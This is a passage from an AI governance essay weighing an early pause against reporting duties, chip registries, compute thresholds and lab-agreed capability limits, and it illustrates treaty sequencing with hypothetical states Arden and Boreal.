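Lifland and colleagues would start with a pause, which is a broad and strict restriction, and move towards finer measurement. Heim and Koessler would instead keep duties light until better measures exist. A pause makes sense as an emergency measure when dangerous models seem close, and Lifland and colleagues would consider skipping it if such models are not close.

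The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to distil and weaker methods to steal. This is plausible, but it would delay China only for a limited time. If China is six and a half months behind, roughly the gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, and an American pause halves China's speed, it would draw level in about 13 months. Barnett concludes that almost any sustained restraint needs international verification.

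Reporting duties avoid this problem because they don't slow anyone down. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed audited disclosure of how companies divide their computing power, a duty that could come before any limit. Domestic law also gives officials practice and exposes mistakes before negotiators copy them into a treaty. But countries may settle on different definitions, which negotiators then have to reconcile. Europe and California, for example, already use different thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

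In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Governments could grant this request before agreeing on any limit, because the employees asked only for the means to slow down and not for a slowdown.

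In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would evolve, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss as the measure, but Anthropic's Kaplan objected. Companies could probably agree on such limits faster than governments could, and change them more easily. However, a company that broke the agreement might face no penalty, Chinese developers might not join, and competition law could hinder agreements between rivals not to build something.

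### What waiting costs

Barnett argues for moving early by asking which losses governments could later undo. If governments decide they want restrictions only after some of these losses have happened, the compute layer may no longer work.

| How hard it would be to undo | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; a catastrophically dangerous model that someone has trained or released |
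| Difficult | Chips with untracked owners; chip production that states cannot track; training spread over many small sites; economies that depend on AI |
| Possible | Compromised monitoring equipment; lobbying by AI companies; governments that refuse inspections |

There may be no clear warning before it is too late. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips are too many. Barnett therefore recommends acting now on steps that do not halt AI development. Governments would trace existing chips, keep chipmaking equipment in few countries, pay for research on monitoring, and require companies to report their chip stocks, capabilities and incidents. The United States and China could also tell each other where their large data centres are. Limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering them to cloud services is another step, but it would make universities and start-ups depend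 more heavily on a few large companies.

A rough calculation shows how much early tracking could achieve. Suppose the owners of a million chips are untraceable today, the number of such chips doubles every year until a registry starts, and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. If states start the registry now, in two years those million chips will be able to do the work of 36 million of today's. If states wait two years, there will be 4 million untraced chips, able to do the work of 144 million of today's. Starting now cuts untraced effective computing power to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but it still grows 36-fold unless states also slow algorithmic research.

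The case against early rules is that governments may adopt a bad standard and then struggle to change it. A treaty signed in 2024 with California's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would already fail to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and a test standard based on one of AISI's simulated networks could become outdated just as quickly.

Early rules may also burden only those who obey them. A registry lists only the chips that owners register, and smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China. If Boreal limited its companies before it could check Arden's, Arden could use the time to overtake it. This is a serious objection to early limits but a weak one to early reporting, which would require Boreal to give up little more than some secrecy.

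A rule is a good candidate for early adoption if states would lose much of its benefit by starting late and could easily correct or drop it later. Chip registration and incident reports meet this test, but a fixed ceiling on training compute does not, because a ceiling that is too low blocks useful models and one that is too high gives states a false sense of security.

Arden and Boreal might start both kinds of report provisionally on the day they sign, along with a ban on using AI to attack hospitals. They could make tests compulsory once their institutes had tried the same methods on the same models and got similar results. The power to refuse permission could follow once inspectors could confirm which model the testers had examined, or on a fixed date if that took too long. A model far more dangerous than Heron might appear before then, so the first agreement would also need a procedure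 for an emergency pause.
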